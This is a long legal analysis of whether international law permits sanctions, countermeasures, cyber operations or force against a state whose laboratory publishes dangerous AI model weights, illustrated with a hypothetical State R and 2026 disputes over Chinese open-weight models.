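# International Legal Grounds for Sanctions or Force against a State That Releases AI Weights

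## Weight release and the kinds of coercion international law distinguishes

A weight release is the publication of a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download them. A government that thinks a model is dangerous may want to stop another country from releasing it, or to penalise that country afterwards. Whether international law allows this depends partly on how dangerous the model is, but also on the kind of pressure the government chooses, its treaty obligations to the other state, and whether that state has broken a duty of its own. A government can usually cut off voluntary aid without giving a legal reason. It may well need a legal justification to freeze another state's assets, and it needs a much stronger one to use force, such as bombing a laboratory.

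### What a weight release does

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts open-weight models, whose weights are published, with Claude and GPT, which customers reach only through an API, a connection to the developer's servers. A developer that sells access this way can turn a user away or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights it can do neither, because people can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can also cheaply remove the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) points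 to thousands of versions on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, with every safeguard deliberately removed. The same three researchers also consider open weights valuable because they give startups, teachers and independent researchers tools they otherwise couldn't get.

The strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company announced it on 23 October in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promising to release the weights by 4 November, and met that date. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first closed model to reach the same score had done so 64 days before the weights came out. Moonshot had tried to limit misuse by removing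 material about cyberattacks from the training data. The released model still solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the previous model 33.3%. If the released model's hacking ability proves too dangerous, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can recall the copies.

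### Where international law comes from, and who enforces it

States have no common parliament, so their law comes mainly from treaties and from custom, which Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945) describes as "a general practice accepted as law". The same article adds general principles of law, with court decisions and scholars' writings as aids for working out what the rules are. Crawford, in *The sources of international law*, treats this list as reflecting the recognised sources and connects their diffuse character with the decentralised way states make law. Even if many governments disapprove of a weight release, a government that wants to call it unlawful must find a treaty that the releasing state has joined, or a practice general and settled enough to bind that state as custom.

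The two most important texts here are the United Nations Charter and the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles. The Charter, a treaty to which practically every state is party, contains the ban on force and sets up the Security Council. The Commission is the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, and its Articles are not a treaty. *Introduction and Overview*, by Bodansky and Crook, records that the General Assembly commended the Articles to governments in December 2001 and left open whether to adopt them later. Their authority therefore depends on how well they restate custom. Bodansky and Crook also describe them as "secondary" rules, which cover when a state is responsible for a breach and what follows from it. The "primary" rules of conduct come from treaties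 and custom, so none of the 59 articles addresses whether a state may publish an AI model.

No world police force enforces international law. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, either in advance or for the particular case, and its judgment binds only them. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a substantive decision. The Council has no troops except those that states provide.

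States therefore do much of the enforcement themselves. The International Law Commission (2001), in its draft commentary on countermeasures, calls this a "decentralised system" and warns that self-help is open to abuse, which inequality between states makes worse. A state with a large economy can punish a smaller one for a real or supposed breach far more easily than the smaller one can respond.

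### The ladder of coercion

Coercive acts can be ranked roughly by what a state must show before it may use them. This ranking does not reflect how much harm they cause, since a lawful embargo by a large trading partner can hurt a country more than the unlawful seizure of one ship.

Retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty, is the form of coercion that needs the least legal justification. The International Law Commission gives as examples limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. A state using retorsion does not have to prove anything about the target's conduct. It only has to be sure that the act would not break a duty it owes the target, such as one under a trade treaty.

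If a state's response would breach a duty it owes the target, the state needs a legal excuse, usually that the response is a countermeasure. For example, it might suspend a trade agreement that is still in force. The state must show that the target has already committed an internationally wrongful act against it, meaning conduct that is attributable to the target and breaches one of the target's international obligations. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to bring the target back into compliance, not to punish it. The International Law Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If the target turns out to have done nothing wrong, the responding state may itself be the wrongdoer, even if it acted in good faith.

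A government that cannot point to any prior wrong can still try to excuse its breach by pleading necessity. Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles, it must show that breaking its obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that the breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community. It cannot rely on this plea if it helped bring about the peril.

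The third level of coercion is action by the Security Council. Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine members must vote in favour, and no permanent member may use its veto. Unlike countermeasures, measures against a threat to the peace do not require that anyone has broken the law. Under Article 41, the Council may then order economic and diplomatic measures that every UN member must carry out. These include interrupting postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication", which may be relevant when the dangerous object is a file on a server.

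Force is the most severe form of coercion. A state that uses force without the target's consent must show either that the Security Council authorised it or that the state is defending itself, or another state at that state's request, against an armed attack.

In everyday use, "sanctions" can mean a single government's export ban, the joint penalties of a group of states or a Security Council embargo. The International Law Commission calls the term imprecise and notes that the UN Charter's chapter on enforcement refers only to "measures". Here, "sanctions" means economic or diplomatic penalties, whoever imposes them. Calling a penalty a sanction doesn't settle whether it is lawful, since it may be retorsion, a countermeasure, a Security Council measure or simply a breach of international law.

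### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". The closing phrase makes the ban wide enough to cover the bombing of a foreign data centre, even if the attacker takes no territory and leaves the other government in office. The ban also covers threats, so an ultimatum to call off a release or face an air strike needs a justification even if no strike follows.

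The Charter does not define force. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, a chapter on how these rules apply to nuclear weapons, sets out the generally accepted rules. The ban on force is part of both customary and treaty law. Acts that kill or injure people, or damage or destroy objects, are plainly force, while economic or political pressure alone is not, even when it is severe. Computer operations are harder to classify. In the chapter's example of an attack on a nuclear control system, an outage of seconds or a couple of minutes might not count as force, but a longer one probably would. An operation that wiped a model from a laboratory's machines before publication would be similarly hard to classify. Article 2(4) also binds only states, so a private company's conduct can violate it only if a state is responsible for that conduct.

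The prohibition on force has two recognised exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force under Article 42 if it considers that measures short of force would be inadequate or have proved so. A state may also defend itself under Article 51, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. How grave the attack must be is disputed. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest forms of force and rejects the United States' view that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence.

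Consent is often listed as a third exception, though it works differently. Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles, an act is not wrongful towards a state that has validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A government that wanted to shut down a laboratory on its own soil and lacked the means could invite foreign forces to help, but a government that supported the release would not.

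### The State R case

A laboratory in State R, an invented country, announces that it will publish the weights of a new model in 30 days. Evaluators say that the model gives material help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. States A, B and C object. A permanent member of the Security Council is R's ally. Nobody has yet used the model to harm anyone, but the danger is that some unknown person may do so later.

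Both the notice period and the danger are plausible. Moonshot gave 12 days' notice before releasing the Kimi weights. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus that future models are highly likely to give significant help to motivated users with only average expertise, in fields from creating new pathogens to automated cyberattack. The ally matters because it can veto a Council embargo, an authorisation of force and any Council measure to enforce a court judgment against R.

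In one variant of the case, the laboratory is private and R declines to stop it. In the other, the laboratory is an organ of R, such as a ministry's research institute. Article 4 of the ILC Articles attributes an organ's conduct to the state, so in the second variant the release is R's act. A private laboratory's conduct is normally its own. It becomes R's if R's law empowers the laboratory to exercise governmental authority and it publishes in that capacity (Article 5), if it acts on R's instructions or under R's direction or control (Article 8), or if R acknowledges the release and adopts it as its own (Article 11). Otherwise A, B and C can complain only of R's failure to stop the release, which is a wrongful act under Article 2 only if R had a duty to prevent it. In both variants, A, B and C must show that the conduct is attributable to R and that it breached an obligation R owed.

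The claims open to A, B and C depend as much on when they act as on who publishes the weights. During the 30 days they can still prevent the release, but they have little to accuse R of, because under Article 14 of the ILC Articles a state does not breach a duty to prevent an event until the event occurs. After publication, R may have breached a duty, if it owed them one at all, but they would gain much less from pressing the claim. A state responsible for a wrong must normally restore the earlier situation, but Article 35 lifts that duty where restoration is materially impossible, as it is once strangers in many countries hold copies. A, B and C could still demand that R take down the official download page, pay for any damage the breach caused and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it will not release the next model.

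## Sanctions and interference that may need no legal excuse

States A, B and C can put considerable pressure on State R without accusing it of breaking any rule. General international law does not oblige a state to trade with another, lend it money, admit its citizens or sell it computer chips. A government that stops doing these things is normally engaging only in retorsion, an unfriendly act that needs no legal justification. Treaties limit this freedom, particularly in trade. Other rules protect state property and companies in third countries, and a state may not coerce another over matters that the other has the right to decide for itself.

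### Refusing trade, aid and entry

The leading authority is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. Lawyers cite it mostly for its rulings on force, because the United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and armed the contra rebels, but Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid in 1981, cut the import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% in 1983 and imposed a general trade embargo in May 1985. The Court did not regard any of this as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. It said a state need not keep up trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it.

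The United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956, and the Court held that the embargo violated it, though the end of aid and the smaller sugar quota did not. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and President Reagan had declared Nicaragua a threat to US national security. The Court assessed necessity for itself and was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary. The United States had given notice to end the treaty on the day it announced the embargo, but the notice took a year to take effect.

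Much of what A would try first needs no legal excuse. A can end voluntary aid and refuse visas to the laboratory's staff, although a country that hosts an international organisation usually has to admit other states' delegates. It can put the laboratory on a trade blacklist such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which makes suppliers obtain a licence before they sell American goods or technology to a named company. A can also forbid websites and companies in its territory to host or use R's model. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to receive information "regardless of frontiers", so if A is a party, it would have to show that the ban was necessary, for example for national security.

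### The security exception in trade law

A ban on selling chips to R is harder to classify, because most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids most bans on imports and exports and requires each member to treat all the others equally. If A and R are both members, a chip embargo against R alone will normally break these rules unless an exception covers it.

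Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and other goods bound for a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A measure that meets these terms does not breach the treaty, so the state needs no further excuse. The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" leave the whole decision to the state that invokes the article. On that reading, no WTO panel could reject a chip embargo that a government had called a security measure.

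A panel rejected that reading in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it must decide objectively whether one of the three situations exists. It described an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Once such a situation exists, the state may largely judge for itself what its essential interests are and what protecting them requires. But it must do so in good faith, and the measure must be plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 plainly met the test.

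Later panels have used the same approach and ruled at least partly against the states invoking security. In *Saudi Arabia – Measures concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), the panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency and that this could explain why Saudi Arabia had kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. It saw no connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a channel that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022, panels ruled against US steel and aluminium tariffs because worldwide overcapacity was not an emergency of the required gravity. Another panel that month reached the same conclusion about US concerns over repression in Hong Kong, which the United States had cited to justify a rule on labelling Hong Kong goods.

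These rulings are a limited restraint on a determined government. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a member that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the panel's report without legal effect, unless both sides have agreed to arbitrate appeals instead. The United States has made no such agreement, and it blocked the 2022 reports by appealing them. When China filed a WTO complaint about US chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security.

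### Frozen reserves and foreign companies

A freeze on R's assets goes further than a refusal to deal, because A takes control of property R already owns. Governments keep much of their foreign-currency reserves abroad, and the law of state immunity gives central-bank property special protection. The UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property (2004), which is not yet in force, treats this property as non-commercial, so creditors with a court judgment generally cannot seize it unless the state consents.

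Lawyers disagree about whether this immunity covers a freeze that a government orders without going through its courts. Ingrid Brunk, an American scholar of foreign relations law, argues that immunity protects only against judicial proceedings, so a freeze by the executive does not infringe it. Others reply that immunity rests on the equality of states, and that it would be odd to bar courts from taking a state's money but allow the executive to take it. The International Court of Justice did not have to settle the point in *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), because it found that it had no jurisdiction over Iran's claim for its central bank. The court held that the United States had violated a 1955 treaty by its treatment of other Iranian companies, so a freeze on private property may also be unlawful if a treaty protects the owner.

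The largest recent freeze is only a limited precedent for A. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their partners immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, those governments could defend the freeze as a response to a serious breach even if it infringed Russia's immunity. A could not use that defence unless R had broken the law first.

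Secondary sanctions are penalties on a company in a third country for dealing with the target. Suppose a cloud company in State D hosts R's model. If A stops buying from that company, or keeps it out of A's market, A is refusing to deal, and the main obstacle is A's trade treaties with D. If A fines the company for what it did in D, A is claiming the power to regulate conduct in another state. International law generally requires some link to A for this, such as the company's nationality, an effect in A or a threat to A's security. How strong the link must be is much disputed.

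The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the US Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which lets Americans whose property Cuba confiscated sue foreign companies that profit from it. The European Union responded with a law forbidding its companies to comply. According to UN News (2025), the General Assembly resolution against the US embargo of Cuba again called on states to reject laws like Helms-Burton. A dispute from 1982 is closer to the AI case. The United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not control them abroad on that basis. American controls on chips in Asian data centres rest on a similar claim of authority over goods that have already left the country.

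### When economic pressure becomes intervention

Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, pressure on a state violates the rule against intervention only if it is coercive and concerns a matter that the state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Arming rebels until R regulates its laboratories more strictly would obviously be coercive, while asking R to do so would not. Economic pressure lies in between, and the Court's refusal to condemn even a general embargo suggests that the threshold for coercion is high.

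Many governments want a lower one. In its 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, the General Assembly stated that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating "the exercise of its sovereign rights". The Assembly now regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures", by which it generally means sanctions that the Security Council has not ordered. It did so again in resolution 80/209, *Human rights and unilateral coercive measures*, in the session that opened in September 2025. In June 2025 it voted to make 4 December an international day against such measures. The United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* records 116 votes in favour, 51 against and 6 abstentions, including those of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

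China presented the majority's case on 1 October 2026 in a joint statement for 28 countries, including Russia, Egypt and Iran. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reports their main complaints, which are that unilateral coercive measures interfere in other countries' internal affairs, bypass multilateral institutions and hurt ordinary people. The harm to ordinary people gets worse when banks and traders refuse even lawful business for fear of secondary sanctions. The United States and its allies answer that each state may choose its trading partners, that targeted sanctions are a peaceful way to respond to aggression or abuses, and that exemptions can protect food and medicine.

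The votes do not make unilateral sanctions unlawful. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a customary rule needs general practice as well as declarations. The states that impose the most sanctions vote against the resolutions, and some that vote in favour use economic pressure themselves. In October 2025, for instance, China announced controls on rare earths that would have covered goods made abroad with Chinese materials, though it later suspended the controls. The votes still matter for State R because, if A defends an embargo as an ordinary exercise of sovereignty, well over half the members of the United Nations may reject that argument without considering the model.

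### The 2026 threats against Chinese model makers

In 2026 the United States considered penalising some of the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. The first report of this came on 17 June. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, said that in 2025 a US interagency committee had approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek was accused of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing the list to hold back Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

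Moonshot AI had just unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that competed with the best American ones, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on 21 July. He said that the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for signs that their makers had stolen American intellectual property, and that it could sanction companies that had. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) explains that the suspected method was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Bessent added that the administration supported open-source models. On 20 July, Axios had reported that officials were considering a complete ban on Chinese ones, but officials then distanced themselves from that report.

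China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July in a statement summarised in China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry called the accusations baseless in fact and law and described the American approach as "AI hegemony". It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened to take all necessary measures if the United States substantially harmed China's interests. It also pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

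Bessent's threat had produced no announced sanctions by the start of December. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the United States had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation. The Commerce Department had added one such company, Zhipu (also called Z.AI), in January 2025, but for a different reason. It said that Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military. The listing did not stop Zhipu from publishing the weights of GLM-4.5 that July.

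The United States instead restricted access to computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting, in third countries, the advanced American chips they could not import. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that overseas data centres serving customers from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must identify who uses their machines. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) explains that the rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it simply by using a foreign subsidiary. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, in the everyday sense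 of retaliation.

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Four days later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of helping Chinese firms obtain Nvidia chips (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The order covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand and cites a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*). The order does not find that they had done so, and none of the seven is a Chinese model maker.

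The measures seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The computing rule could push it into 2027. The article also cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who expect the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

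Across these six months the US government variously accused Chinese companies of military ties, copying and getting around chip controls. It did not say that publishing weights was itself wrongful. Its complaint about copying would apply equally to a distilled model kept behind an API, but not to a model that a Chinese laboratory had developed independently, however useful that model was to someone making a biological weapon. The government may well have had other motives. Free Chinese models threaten the revenue of American AI companies, and a government that wants its own developers to publish weights has a reason not to condemn publication in general. But unstated motives do not count towards customary international law, so A, B and C could not cite the episode as evidence that international law forbids a weight release.

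States seeking to sanction a country for releasing AI weights could cite the American chip restrictions to show how little a powerful supplier has to prove. The Commerce Department restricted access to the chips because of a risk. China objected that the accusations lacked a factual basis. That objection would have carried legal weight if the restrictions had broken a treaty and the United States had defended them as countermeasures, because a countermeasure requires an actual breach by the target state.

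### Cyber operations below the level of force

Refusing to sell chips does not stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, but a cyber operation that disrupted the laboratory might. If the operation fell short of force, its legality would depend on whether states have a separate duty to respect one another's sovereignty in cyberspace, or whether international law forbids only operations that amount to force or coercive intervention.

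France and the African Union take the strict view. The French defence ministry stated in a 2019 paper that another state may breach France's sovereignty by intruding into French computer systems without authorisation, or by producing any effects on French territory by digital means. The African Union's 2024 common position, adopted for its 55 member states, treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful, regardless of how much harm it causes.

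The United Kingdom rejects the rule altogether. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said in 2018 that sovereignty is a principle underlying other rules, but that he could not derive a specific prohibition on cyber operations from it beyond the ban on intervention. Suella Braverman, a successor, repeated this position in 2022 and added that an operation can be coercive if it takes away a state's control over matters the state is entitled to decide.

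The American position is less definite. In 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that remote operations on computers abroad are not automatically unlawful, but that some could be unlawful even if they fell short of force. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Defense Department's top lawyer, said that state practice was not widespread and consistent enough to establish a general prohibition on such operations, and he likened this view to Britain's. Several other states, including Germany and Canada, accept that sovereignty is a binding rule but say that operations with negligible effects do not violate it.

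The analogy with physical intrusion supports the stricter governments. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters without permission, even though those mines had damaged British warships and killed sailors. If foreign agents may not enter a laboratory and switch off a computer, it is not obvious why they may switch it off from abroad. Britain and the United States base their argument on what states do. Governments constantly enter one another's networks, and victims that name the culprit often do not say which legal rule it broke. More governments now endorse a rule of sovereignty than deny it, but they disagree on how much interference it allows.

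### What A, B and C could do to State R

On the day the laboratory announces the release, A, B and C can stop aid to R, refuse visas to the people responsible and bar their own suppliers from selling to the laboratory. They can also prepare orders against hosting the model on their own territory. They don't have to prove that the evaluators are right to do any of this, and it matters little whether the laboratory is private or belongs to R. The threat of losing chips for its next model may persuade a company that depends on imports to cancel the release. A laboratory that cares more about this release than about its next model can accept that loss, because it has already finished training the model it plans to release.

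If R belongs to the WTO, a wider chip embargo carries more legal risk. A could easily describe protection from biological attack as an essential security interest. It would find it harder to show that the announcement had created an "emergency in international relations", especially if its relations with R were otherwise normal. Under the panels' approach, A might strengthen its case by recalling its ambassador and breaking off other dealings, but this would make a negotiated delay less likely. A could not leave the WTO in time, because withdrawal takes six months and the release is 30 days away. If R's military also used the chips, A could rely on the clause about goods for a military establishment, which does not require an emergency.

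A freeze on R's central-bank reserves would put more pressure on the government than any of these steps, but it is also the economic measure most likely to need a legal excuse. A response of that size would be hard to defend if the laboratory were private and R had merely declined to regulate it. A could use access to its own market as leverage against companies in State D that planned to host the weights. Trying to fine them would start a dispute with D, whose help A might need to get copies taken down.

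The legality of a cyber operation by A against the laboratory would depend heavily on which view of sovereignty prevailed. On the French or African view, A would commit a breach as soon as it entered computers in R without permission, and it would then need to justify the operation as a countermeasure or under the plea of necessity. On the British view, A would still have to show that it was not coercing R. That would be difficult if the laboratory were an organ of R, because A would be overriding the government's own decision to publish. If the laboratory were private, A could argue that it had interfered only with a company and not with R's policy, but R would reply that its policy was to allow companies to publish.

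A has a stronger reply if R had a legal duty to prevent the release. The rule against intervention protects only choices that international law leaves to each state, and R could not claim to be free to permit something it had a duty to stop. On the British view, A might then need no excuse.

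## Whether releasing weights breaches international law

To establish that State R has committed a wrongful act, A, B and C must show that the conduct is attributable to R and that it breaches an international obligation R owes. Attribution is seldom the main difficulty, because even if a private company publishes the weights, the three states can complain of R's own failure to stop it. Breach is much harder to show because states have made no rule about releasing weights. A, B and C would have to rely on rules that grew out of disputes over smelter fumes, sea mines, greenhouse gases and biological weapons.

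### When a release is the state's own act

Article 4 of the ILC Articles covers state organs at every level of government, so a provincial research agency counts as much as a national ministry. R cannot avoid responsibility by calling the agency independent in domestic law if the agency in fact works as part of the government. R would still be responsible if the agency's director had ignored an order to wait, because under Article 7 a state is responsible for officials who disobey instructions, provided they act in their official capacity. An employee who stole the weights and posted them from home would probably be acting privately, and R would then be responsible at most for poor security.

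A laboratory's release does not count as R's act just because the government funds or owns the laboratory. Article 5 applies only if the laboratory was using governmental authority when it published. A railway company with police powers, for example, acts for the state when its officers arrest someone, but not when it sells a ticket. Training and publishing a model usually looks more like selling a ticket than making an arrest.

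Control under Article 8 is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the contra rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. An order to publish the particular model would meet that standard, but research grants, cheap electricity and a national strategy praising open models would not.

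R can also become responsible afterwards, under Article 11. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for the occupation once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A minister's congratulations to R's laboratory would not be enough to make R responsible, but R probably would be if its government took over the download site and declared that keeping the model up was national policy.

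None of this is likely to cover an ordinary company, and companies build most of the important models. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI Index. But the Tehran judgment also shows another way to hold R responsible, since Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy even before it endorsed the occupation. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies, whether or not their conduct is attributable to it.

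A, B and C must still show that R had a duty to restrain the company.

### The absence of a treaty or custom on open weights

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Lawyers disagree about how far this still applies, but A, B and C would at least have to name the rule that R broke.

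No treaty in force specifically bans releasing weights. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes it as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The convention requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that made the assessment and decided against a ban would have met this requirement.

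Customary law does not help A, B and C either. Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models, and 64 signatories at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 supported a declaration endorsing open-source AI. In January 2025 the United States put export controls on the weights of the most powerful models but exempted published weights, and it abandoned the rule that May. R could cite all this as evidence that states regard open release as lawful. But those governments were tolerating models much less dangerous than R's, so the fact that they have not banned open release does not show that they would accept every release.

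### Harm from a state's territory

The oldest rule that might apply to R forbids a state from letting others use its territory to cause harm abroad. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The arbitrators in *Trail Smelter* held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing".

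In the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which also condemned Britain's minesweeping, the court stated this rule more broadly, saying that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It held Albania responsible for the damage mines had done to British warships, without finding that Albania had laid them, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning.

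That formula is not limited to pollution, and R's government knows of the danger because the evaluators have described it. A could therefore argue that R is knowingly letting a laboratory on its soil equip people to attack other countries. It does not matter that R does not want anyone attacked, since Canada was held responsible for damage to American crops that it did not intend.

R's best reply is that a person who misuses its model may live anywhere and would probably attack from outside R, whereas the smelter stood in Canada and the mines lay in Albania's waters. The only act that takes place in R is publishing a file, which does not in itself violate another state's rights. R could add that Albania was at fault because it failed to warn ships, whereas the laboratory has given the world 30 days' notice.

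A's claim would be stronger if someone in R ran the model on R's servers to attack A's hospitals, but governments disagree about whether R would have a duty to act even then. Many think a state must act against harmful cyber operations that it knows are coming from its territory. The United States and the United Kingdom have said that state practice does not yet establish such a duty. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended that states "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious" cyber tools, which is close to A's complaint about R. But this norm is voluntary, and a general-purpose model that also writes software and teaches chemistry is not obviously a malicious tool.

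### Due diligence and the climate opinion

Modern cases focus more on how carefully the state behaved than on who used its territory. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes reasonable care does not breach it merely because harm occurs. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duty to prevent pollution. It declared the procedural breach and let the mill already operating keep running.

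The International Court of Justice gave its fullest account of due diligence in its climate opinion, which is not binding but will carry great weight with governments and judges. According to the court, a state must have and enforce laws that regulate the risky activity, look for scientific information about the risk, take account of international standards (including non-binding ones), assess the danger beforehand and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. The state must do more as the harm becomes more likely or more serious, and a rich state with capable institutions must do more than a poor one. The duty applies before any harm has occurred, and a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" fails to meet it.

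If this duty covers AI, R would struggle to show that it has complied. Its government knows of an evaluation that describes a grave danger, has 30 days to act and can presumably order a company to wait. A delay would do R fairly little harm, while nobody can reverse the release. If R has neither assessed the model nor replied to A's questions, A can also accuse it of procedural breaches.

The opinion may give A a claim even before the release, although under Article 14 of the ILC Articles a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The court treated a lack of due diligence as wrongful whether or not harm follows, and listed failure to assess environmental impacts as a possible wrongful act. A could argue that R was already in breach on, say, day 20, because it had done nothing to find out what the laboratory was about to publish.

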